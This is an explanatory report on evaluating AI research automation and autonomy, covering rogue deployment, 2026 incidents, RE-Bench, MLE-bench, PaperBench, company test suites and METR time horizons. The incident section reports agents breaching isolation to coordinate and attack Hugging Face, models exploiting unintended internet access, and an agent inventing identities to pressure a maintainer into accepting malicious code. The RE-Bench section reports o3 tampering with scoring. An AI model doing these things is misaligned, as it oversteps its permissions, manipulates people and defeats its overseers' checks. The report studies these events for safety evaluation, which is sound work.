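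METR has since studied a version of the threat that avoids most of these obstacles. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" involving the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Such an agent would not need to steal weights or find chips, because its developer already provides both.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. None of these tests was about replication, and the models were running with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. The incidents are still some of the best evidence about what models do when nobody is supervising them. (Whether OpenAI's model had crossed a cybersecurity threshold is a separate dispute.)

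OpenAI's incident, which included the Hugging Face breach, was by far the largest. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents assigned each other work, and the agent that started the main message board passed its research to a successor.

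An earlier message board had disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, but agents soon created another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board let agents preserve notes and combine computing power from separate runs. The project could therefore outlast any one agent. The agents did not need to copy themselves, because OpenAI was starting new ones for its tests and some of those found the board.

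In each of the incidents at Anthropic, models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account and tried to get money for a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free email service. Not getting the money would have counted as a failure in a replication test that required a payment, but in practice it barely slowed the model down.

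AISI had its own incident in July, after deliberately allowing internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

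Replication tests had already covered some of the skills involved. RepliBench had found that models were good at using online services, and its tasks included keeping control of a network of machines. The models of 2025 were weak at persisting, whereas OpenAI's agents kept their project going for days. The earlier scores may still have been right, because OpenAI's agents were newer models and nobody was trying to stop them for much of that time. AISI was able to end all its runs within an hour of a security alert because the agents were running on its own machines. It would not have that control over copies scattered across rented servers.

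The tests did not account for separate agents joining forces, or for their reasons for doing so. AISI had looked for spontaneous attempts at self-replication and found none, and the incidents do not contradict that finding. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. A model can evidently act against its developer's wishes for days because it keeps trying to finish an assignment, without any drive to survive or spread.

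To test for that tendency, evaluators have to give a model a task it cannot complete by permitted means and watch what it does. Anthropic's testing before release "did not anticipate" its incidents, but the company has now built a simulation of this kind. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far behaviour in a simulation carries over to the real world.

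## Tests built from machine learning research tasks

Most tests of AI research automation measure how much a model can improve something, such as the speed of a program or the accuracy of its predictions, and compare the result with what people achieved. They use scores because, unlike a replication test, a research task has no clear point of success or failure. The scores are relevant to the thresholds about replacing or helping researchers, but they can't show whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, because each comes from one model working on one small problem.

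### RE-Bench and the time budget

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering, the hands-on work of building and improving AI models. It has seven open-ended environments, each with a problem, some working code and a scoring method. Typical goals are to lower a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) or to shorten a running time, according to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of tests for AI assistants. In one environment, the agent has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip (GPU).

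METR rescaled the results so that the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Suppose the starting program takes ten seconds and the reference solution takes two. On a linear scale, a program that takes four seconds would score (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. An attempt that beats the reference scores more than 1.

Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of them and matched or beat the reference in 24%, so the problems were hard but feasible.

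METR then compared human experts and agents at equal time budgets. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

This is probably because people start slowly but keep improving. Someone new to the code may spend most of two hours reading it, getting it to run and waiting for a first result. An agent reads the same code in seconds and can test many variations in that time. After a few hours, the person knows which changes matter and can build on them, whereas the agents of 2024 tended to keep adjusting their first ideas.

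The time budgets are totals across several attempts, from which METR took the best. For human experts, 32 hours meant four separate eight-hour attempts. Agents could divide the same total into many short runs, which suited them because they gained little from long ones.

Giving agents and experts equal hours is only one fair way to compare them. Google's automation threshold compares total costs, so the natural budget for it is money, and an agent's hour was much cheaper than an expert's. If the concern is speed, calendar time matters more, and sixteen agents working in parallel can use a 32-hour budget in two hours. But real research projects last for months, which favours whoever is still improving after the first day. Reporting only the two-hour result or only the 32-hour result therefore largely determines whether agents or experts appear better.

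The agents in this comparison ran on 2024 models, so the point at which people overtook them is out of date. METR has since used RE-Bench environments to estimate models' time horizons, meaning the length of task each model can complete at a given success rate. A higher score doesn't always mean better engineering. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on the kernel problem in 2025, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

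### Kaggle medals

OpenAI's main public test in this area, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), compares AI agents with a much larger group of people. It gives the agents tasks made from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a set of data. Engineers picked the 75 contests by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025).

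The agent receives the contest description and the data, and has 24 hours to prepare the data, train models and produce a file of predictions. A grading program scores the file and finds where it would have placed among the original human entrants. A high enough placing earns the agent a bronze, silver or gold medal. In a large contest, bronze goes to roughly the top 10% of teams. The main result is the share of contests in which the agent wins any medal.

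At launch, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of contests. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold (software that prompts a model, runs its code and feeds back the results).

These medals represent very different amounts of human work. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) puts the three difficulty levels at under two hours, two to ten hours and more than ten hours of work for a person. However, the entrants on the leaderboard, many of them hobbyists, often had weeks to refine their answers. The agent is at a disadvantage because it has only a day, but a model trained in 2024 also has the advantage of training data that covers techniques invented after older contests closed.

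MLE-bench also rewards skills other than research. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that MLE-bench's emphasis on managing data pipelines and formatting submissions may draw attention away from "core machine learning understanding". This criticism is fair if the aim is to identify an AI scientist, but weaker for an AI engineer, since much of an engineer's job is making pipelines work.

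The scaffold is a more serious problem for measuring what a model can do. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same model could perform very differently on machine learning tasks with different scaffolds. The 16.9% is therefore a score for the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold might have raised it without any change to the model.

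Some MLE-Bench contests have become saturated, meaning that newer models score too high to distinguish them by score. By September 2026, OpenAI was using a version called MLE-Bench Revised, with 72 problems. OpenAI had kept the most informative original contests and replaced others that were saturated or otherwise uninformative. The replacements date from 2025 and 2026 and include a contest on building a virtual cell. Agents can now submit up to three times and see their test score each time.

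OpenAI also changed the comparison. It now gives an AI system extra computing power to generate a set of strong solutions, then reports where a model's solution, produced without that help, ranks among them. The 2024 score measured how often an agent beat most people, but the 2026 score mainly measures how close a model comes to an AI system with more computing power. The two scores are therefore not comparable. OpenAI says the revised version is closer to saturation than the original but more informative.

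### Replicating published papers

In a Kaggle contest, the organiser has already reduced the problem to improving a single score. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to research by having agents replicate 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, an agent has to understand it, write all the code from scratch and run the experiments.

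No single number measures the quality of a replication, so the researchers worked with the papers' authors to break each replication into small requirements, 8,316 in total or about 416 per paper. An AI grader can mark each requirement as met or not, and the marks are combined into a weighted score. A replication that gets the method right but never produces the final results can therefore earn substantial credit.

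The best agent at launch, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21.0% of the available credit across the 20 papers, which doesn't mean that it fully replicated four of them. PhD students and graduates in machine learning did better on a subset of the papers.

Agents in PaperBench soon stopped improving, as they did in RE-Bench. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its own agents to one hour because two of PaperBench's agent designs had gained little after that. The limit saves money, but the early plateau is also a sign of how far those agents were from a researcher who might spend weeks on a replication.

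Full replication is expensive to test, so Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the grader checks the code without running it. A model can score well on this version without testing whether its experiment works. Code-Dev therefore omits much of what makes replication harder than programming, and its scores are weak evidence of a model's ability to do research.

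Even full replication starts from an idea that has already succeeded. The agent learns from the paper what to build and roughly what result to expect, while the original researchers may have abandoned several other ideas first. PaperBench does not test this search for a workable idea, which often takes much of the time in research.

### The companies' own suites

Developers also build tests from their own work. These tests should resemble the job more closely, but outsiders can't easily reproduce them. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, describes measuring whether models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer as "a key goal".

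OpenAI tested its models on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. It restored its code to the state just before an employee made a change, described the change to the model and let the model edit the files. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked. The o3 model succeeded on 44% of these tasks and the smaller o4-mini on 39%. Each task comes from an employee's real work, but a person had already decided that the change was worth making and written down what it should do.

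The same models got nearly perfect scores on coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews. OpenAI pointed out that interview questions take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. o3 did better than o4-mini at pull requests but worse on PaperBench, where it scored 18% and o4-mini scored 24%. Relying on any one of these tests could therefore give the wrong ranking.

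By the time of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the suite consisted of the pull requests, 30 of the Kaggle contests, ten of the PaperBench papers and a set of questions called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI replaced this suite when it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, saying that some tests were nearing saturation and that OpenAI-Proof Q&A had turned out to contain problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. The new suite has the revised Kaggle test and four other parts, none of which involves replicating papers.

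The research debugging test, in which Astra fell short of the indicative threshold for High, uses 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra's score of 78% corresponds to 32 bugs fixed, and one more would have added 2.4 percentage points. If the bugs were a random sample of those researchers encounter, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points either way. When a score is close to a cut-off, a test this small can't show which side the model is on.

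OpenAI chose debugging because it expects the skill to be an early sign of wider research ability. Finding a bug means searching through a lot of information but rarely requires new infrastructure, and bugs waste computing power and time. The test also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, without being told what to look for. These tasks are closer than most test tasks to the open-ended part of a researcher's job.

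In another part of the suite, NanoGPT, the model gets one GPU and has to speed up the training of a small language model. If the original code takes time *t₀* to reach a target and the improved code takes *t*, the score is 1 − *t*/*t₀*. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it is about 3.6 times as fast as the original. Doubling the speed again would raise the score only to about 86%, so a small difference near the top of the scale can reflect a large gain in speed.

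PostTrainBench Lite tests the later stage of training, in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful one. The AI agent gets a small open model, one GPU and five hours to improve the model's results on a given benchmark, and it chooses the data and training method itself. A score of 1 means the agent's model matched the reference version, a copy of the same small model already trained to follow instructions. The agent can concentrate on one benchmark, whereas the team that trained the reference version, perhaps over months, was building a general assistant. Scores are capped at 1, so an agent that far exceeds the reference version scores the same as one that only matches it.

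The remaining test, KernelGen 1P, measures how well a model writes fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. A model has less published code to imitate for this hardware than for standard chips. OpenAI reports that Astra performed strongly, but a kernel is still a small program with a clear measure of success.

Anthropic has used similar tasks, with cut-offs that it translates into hours of human work. In its training task, where a model speeds up the training of a small language model, Anthropic equated an average speed-up of more than 4× with four to eight hours of expert effort. On the hardest version of its kernel task, the cut-off was a 300× speed-up, which represented 40 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental scaffold. Its result with the standard scaffold was less than half that, so testing with the standard scaffold alone would have put the model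 below the 40-hour mark.

Data Science Dojo, a data science training company, reported that Claude Mythos 5 later reached a 69.61× speed-up on the training task. This is about 17 times the 4× cut-off, but the human work needed doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the speed-up. A 4× speed-up is two doublings, and 69.61× is about six. If each doubling took an expert equally long, the result would represent about three times the effort, or roughly 12 to 24 hours. Later doublings are usually harder to find, so the true figure could be much higher. The estimate of human hours for a cut-off is therefore not much help once a model is far past it.

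The research debugging score also went out of date quickly. Eleven weeks after publishing it, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which scores influenced a decision, which can be hard to tell from a long list.

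### Which parts of the job the tests cover

Software engineering is only part of AI research. The table compares the main activities of an AI researcher with what a model has to do in each group of tests.

| Activity | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | Company suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | No; METR sets the goal | No; the contest sets the goal | No; the paper sets the goal | Very little; six debugging tasks don't specify what to look for |
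| Designing experiments | Partly; small experiments to raise a known score | Partly; choice of models and settings | Little; the paper describes the experiments | Partly; PostTrainBench Lite leaves the method open |
| Writing code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from scratch | Yes |
| Running large training jobs | No | No | No | No; NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite use one GPU |
| Interpreting results | Partly; the score shows what worked | Partly; the agent can check its predictions | Partly; the paper gives the expected findings | Partly; debugging means explaining odd results |
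| Coordinating with others | No | No | No | No |

Every column has gaps in nearly the same places. Adding another coding task to the suite would make the estimate of coding ability more precise but would provide almost no information about a model's ability to choose problems or coordinate. A model that did well on all of these tests would have shown the same few abilities several times.

The covered rows are also roughly where AI already does much of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code and run experiments, while people set priorities and assess results. This division of work doesn't prove that models are bad at setting priorities, since people may have other reasons for keeping that task.

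Progress may also be uneven because tasks that a computer can score automatically are easy to use for training as well as testing. A model can attempt such a task thousands of times and learn from the scores. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* trains models this way on artificial machine learning tasks. Models may therefore improve fastest at the activities that developers measure best, which would make the tests a poor guide to how well models do other research work.

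### High scores and low scores

The main argument against treating a high score as evidence of research ability is that these tasks give quick, clear feedback, which real research often lacks. In a kernel task, the model can find out within minutes whether a change made the program faster, which is the agreed goal. A researcher often has to decide whether an idea that works on a small model will work on one a thousand times larger, where the experiment costs millions of dollars and can't be repeated many times. OpenAI accepts this limit for NanoGPT, writing that the test does not show that a model can "design, derisk, and operate" training runs at the largest scale.

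Defenders of the tests can reply that a lot of research consists of this kind of work, such as speeding up code, finding bugs and rerunning experiments. A laboratory with AI help on those tasks would get more done even if people still had all the ideas. A high score can therefore be good evidence that a model meets OpenAI's High threshold, which is about assistance, but it is weak evidence that the model meets Anthropic's replacement condition, which covers the whole research staff.

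Low scores can support firmer conclusions. A model that usually fails to make a clearly described change to existing code can't do the whole job of a research engineer, however good its ideas are. OpenAI used this reasoning in April 2025 to conclude that o3 was below High. It noted that its well-specified coding tasks were much simpler than a competent research assistant's work, and that the models did poorly on more realistic or open-ended tests.

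A low test score shows that a model can't do a job only if the job requires the tested skill. A model that writes poor kernels can't replace Anthropic's entire research staff, because some of them write kernels. It could still replace a Google team that works on data quality, which would be enough under one reading of Google's threshold. It could also greatly speed up researchers who don't write kernels. So the evaluator has to know what the threshold requires before treating a low score as reassuring.

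A low score rules out an ability only if the failure also comes from the model. OpenAI suspected that its earlier model o3-mini did badly on pull requests partly because it had trouble with the format for using tools, which better prompts or a little extra training might have fixed. Faults in the test can also lower scores, as the unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A did for every model. To rule out an ability, an evaluator should try several scaffolds, check that people can solve the tasks, and allow a wide margin below the cut-off.

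When a developer has taken these steps, a low score on a narrow test can be more useful than a middling score on a realistic one, because the reason for the failure is clearer. But this evidence is only available while models still fail. A few years ago, OpenAI's interview questions could have helped show that a model couldn't do a research engineer's job. Models now answer nearly all of the coding questions correctly, so the results are compatible with almost any level of research ability above that of a good job applicant.

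## Measuring ability by the length of task a model can finish

A Kaggle medal and a debugging score are on different scales. METR put tasks on a common scale by rating each one according to how long it takes a skilled person, from a three-second question to an eight-hour project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this scale to define the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon seems close to what the autonomy thresholds describe, since both are about how much work a model can do without help.

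### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, which takes about nine minutes. The other seven are the eight-hour environments from RE-Bench.

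METR then recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours rather than two and a half. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no recorded human time.

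Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. An attempt passed if it reached a level that represented human performance. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and the slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

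Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 4-hour length has to be halved 2.31 times, to about 48 minutes. For a 90% success rate, the task has to be about 19 minutes long. On an 8-hour task, the same agent would succeed about 35% of the time.

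The gap in this example is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### Why a week-long horizon is not a week of unsupervised work

A 50% horizon of one working week (40 hours) means the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. With the same slope, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours.

The week also refers to the time a person would need for the task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore finish a week-long task in a day. The 10 to 34 hours that Anthropic's models spent working alone in the 2026 incidents were running times, so they are weak evidence of the models' time horizons.

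A week at work usually consists of several separate tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

The people METR timed were also new to the material, as a freelancer or new employee would be. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours.

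Retrying a failed task doesn't always help. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt would have helped only with the mixed group.

### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over this period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They extrapolated that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

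In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for the period since 2024 fell to 89 days.

The table shows horizons from the revised set. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Unlike the earlier figures, they include a March correction to the curve fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

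| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that should take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly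 every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month by about mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in the original extrapolation.

### When models outrun the tasks

A horizon is easiest to estimate when an agent succeeds at most shorter tasks and fails at most longer ones, because the data then fall on both sides of the 50% point. By early 2026, there were few tasks left that the best models failed. The revised set had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more.

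Because there are so few long tasks, results on short ones can shift the estimated horizon in unexpected ways. METR (2026) tested this in March by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

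METR fitted several other reasonable curves to the same data. These curves changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, including one environment where the success rate had risen from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. This could have meant that the model had seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere.

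The confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for errors in the human completion times. METR's longer tasks have not removed that second source of uncertainty. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

### How good are the human times?

METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of about four. An expert estimate of 40 hours for a task that really takes 10 would not be unusual. The lengths of the longest tasks in the set are especially likely to be overestimates, because some of those tasks may be in that group only because of an error. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

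Another problem has the opposite effect, making time horizons look too short. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, the ones lasting a minute or more. People who gave up or ran out of time would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

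The defence of the method is that such errors affect all models in much the same way. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this. A systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can check, the error would grow with task length and could distort the trend too.

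Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required less improvement than the chart suggests, and the later growth more.

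### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so time horizons measured on them may overstate progress on other work.

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This gives some reassurance that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks, though even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring.

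The November update included work that depends more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On the design task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a reliable growth rate yet.

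Horizons also differ by field. METR has found that they grow exponentially in other domains too, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A software horizon therefore can't be applied to fields such as biology or management without separate tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, and estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

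The comparison is less damaging to METR than the title implies, because it uses horizons extrapolated from another index rather than measured on METR's tasks. If the companies' times reflect people who know the work well, the contractor-to-maintainer ratio of 5 to 18 could also explain a large part of the gap. It would not explain all of it. The practical warning is sound either way, since a company that took the chart at face value could badly overestimate what its agents can do with its employees' real assignments. (Whether work that passes a test is good enough to use is a further question.)

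### How firm is the trend?

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon. The revised task set partly supports this, because the old and new sets give overlapping intervals for the doubling time since 2023. But the revision also lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress look faster. METR attributes these shifts to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024.

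Researchers also disagree about the shape of the growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that the data are compatible with more than one growth curve. The choice of curve could greatly change a forecast for several years ahead, though it may make little difference over the next few months.

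Progress can surprise even a good forecaster within a few months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Astra's horizon of a working week is roughly at the top of Cotra's range.

### Can a horizon stand for a threshold?

None of the seven conditions in OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's frameworks mentions a time horizon, although Anthropic has used the ability to do a range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint for further testing. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release for evidence on whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, but did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

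As with scores on other research tasks, a short time horizon is useful evidence that a model can't replace a whole research staff, but a long one is much weaker evidence that it can.

OpenAI's High level is about assistance, so the value of a given horizon depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and each new attempt is independent. People would have to check two attempts, on average, to get one success. If each check takes 4 hours, they spend 8 hours instead of 40. If each takes 20 hours, they save nothing. The same horizon could therefore put a company well past High or not speed up its work at all.

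The doubling time is an unreliable measure for Anthropic's second condition, under which the rate of AI progress must double, because the result depends on the baseline and the task set. Going from 207 days to 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate, which is very close to double. But METR had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and compared with that figure there has been no speedup. Neither comparison shows whether automation was the cause.

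A company can't translate a time horizon directly into any of these thresholds. At best, it could use one as a signal to investigate further.

### Should development stop at two months?

The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's framework proposes a much bigger role for the horizon. Development would halt once METR's 50% horizon, measured by an independent body, passed two months.

Two months is about 334 working hours. Reaching that from Astra's 40 hours would take about three doublings, or 11 months at the latest rate. Counting every calendar hour instead would raise the limit to about 1,460 hours, which would be reached nearly eight months later. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% would add a similar delay, assuming a slope of 0.6. A rule clear enough to bind a company would have to specify both how to count the hours and what success rate to require.

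A time horizon measured on software tasks could also overstate or understate how close AI is to automating research. An agent might do the equivalent of two months' work converting a large program to another language, with a test to check every step, and still be unable to pick a worthwhile experiment. Or researchers might divide two-month projects into week-long pieces, give those to agents, and speed up AI research long before any agent could manage a whole project. Understating is the more serious error for a rule meant to take effect early.

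Measuring such a horizon would require tasks both shorter and longer than it, perhaps from two weeks to eight months, that nobody could split into independent parts, and people to attempt them. If half of all attempts fail and take as long as the successes, timing three successful attempts at one two-month task would take six attempts, or about 2,000 hours, which is a full year of one person's work. Twenty such tasks would take 20 person-years, compared with a little over one for the original study.

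This is expensive but feasible for an industry that spends billions on chips. Estimating the times instead would be far cheaper, but a fourfold error would move the halt by two doublings, or about seven months. Evaluators could also use records of finished projects, but they would have to keep the tasks private and find projects that one person had done mostly alone, which are rare among projects lasting months. Experts would have to judge many of the results, because no program can determine whether a research paper is worth publishing.

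The rule would also need a way to handle uncertainty. If the interval were proportionally as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, a measured horizon of 334 hours would have an interval of about 150 to 1,840 hours. A cautious regulator might halt development when the upper limit crossed two months, at a measured horizon of only about 61 hours, not far above Astra's. A company could just as reasonably ask to continue until the lower limit crossed two months, at a measured horizon of about 760 hours.

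Timing also makes it hard to use METR's measurements to stop development at a chosen point. METR publishes horizons only for public models, does not cover all of them, and usually needs at least one or two weeks for a measurement. To measure in time, an independent evaluator would need regular access to models that a company was still training or using only internally.

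## Why a score can misstate what a model can do

A test score records what happened in particular runs under particular conditions. It can understate the model's ability if something other than inability caused the failures, or overstate it if the model passed without doing the task. For a safety threshold, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous, because a developer may use the model with safeguards that are too weak for it. A score that is too high can cause a false alarm, which wastes resources and may lead people to take the next alarm less seriously.

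### Scores that are too low

Evaluators limit how much computing power an agent can use on each task. They usually count it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task on a set of cybersecurity tasks increased the 80% time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher limit also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

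A token limit matters most for long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so an hour-long task needs millions of tokens and a week-long task needs billions. With a fixed budget, agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, which determine whether a model has a long time horizon.

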